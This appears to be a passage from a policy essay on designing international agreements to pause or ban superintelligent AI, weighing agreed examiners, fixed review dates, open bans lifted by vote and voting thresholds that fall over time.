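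Examiners whom all parties have agreed on help most when rivals dispute the evidence. The parties would have to choose them before anyone was close to qualifying, because after that each party would know which examiner favoured it. They could also test candidate examiners on models with planted flaws, as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Governments have accepted outside inspectors before, as Finke notes of the International Atomic Energy Agency, because they feared nuclear war enough to give up some control. They are less likely to let experts decide when a limit should end. A reasonable compromise is for examiners to publish a finding of fact and for governments to vote on it, although governments can ignore the finding, as they have in the International Whaling Commission.

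*A review date* lets every party know when the rules might change, which makes it easier to be patient. Finke warns that if AI developers expect the agreement to lapse, they will use the last years to prepare for a burst of development. A fixed date arrives whether or not AI has become safe, so it works best as an occasion to look at the evidence.

*An open ban with a vote to lift it* gives companies no test to aim at, so no developer can complain that it met the condition and got no licence. People whose objections to superintelligence are not about safety do not have to pretend that they are. But in the model, a party that expects no licence leaves at the lowest threshold, 0.70, so a ban would need heavier sanctions or a widely shared fear of the loss. The Antarctic mining ban has not had to withstand this incentive to leave, because mining there would still lose money.

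A law could combine these remedies by allowing staged permits up to some level of capability, with named examiners and deadlines for reasoned decisions, and banning everything above that level until a scheduled vote. If the ban lapses without agreement, as in Finke's proposal, a party that wants to build can stall, but if it continues unless three quarters vote to lift it, a minority can keep it forever.

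The required majority could instead fall over time. In a body of 32 governments, lifting the ban might take 24 votes at the first review, 22 at the second and 17 at the third. If reviews came every five years, opponents of lifting the ban could hold out for ten or fifteen years, but they would eventually have to persuade about half of the governments that the danger remained. Supporters of a permanent ban would probably refuse to sign an agreement with this rule.
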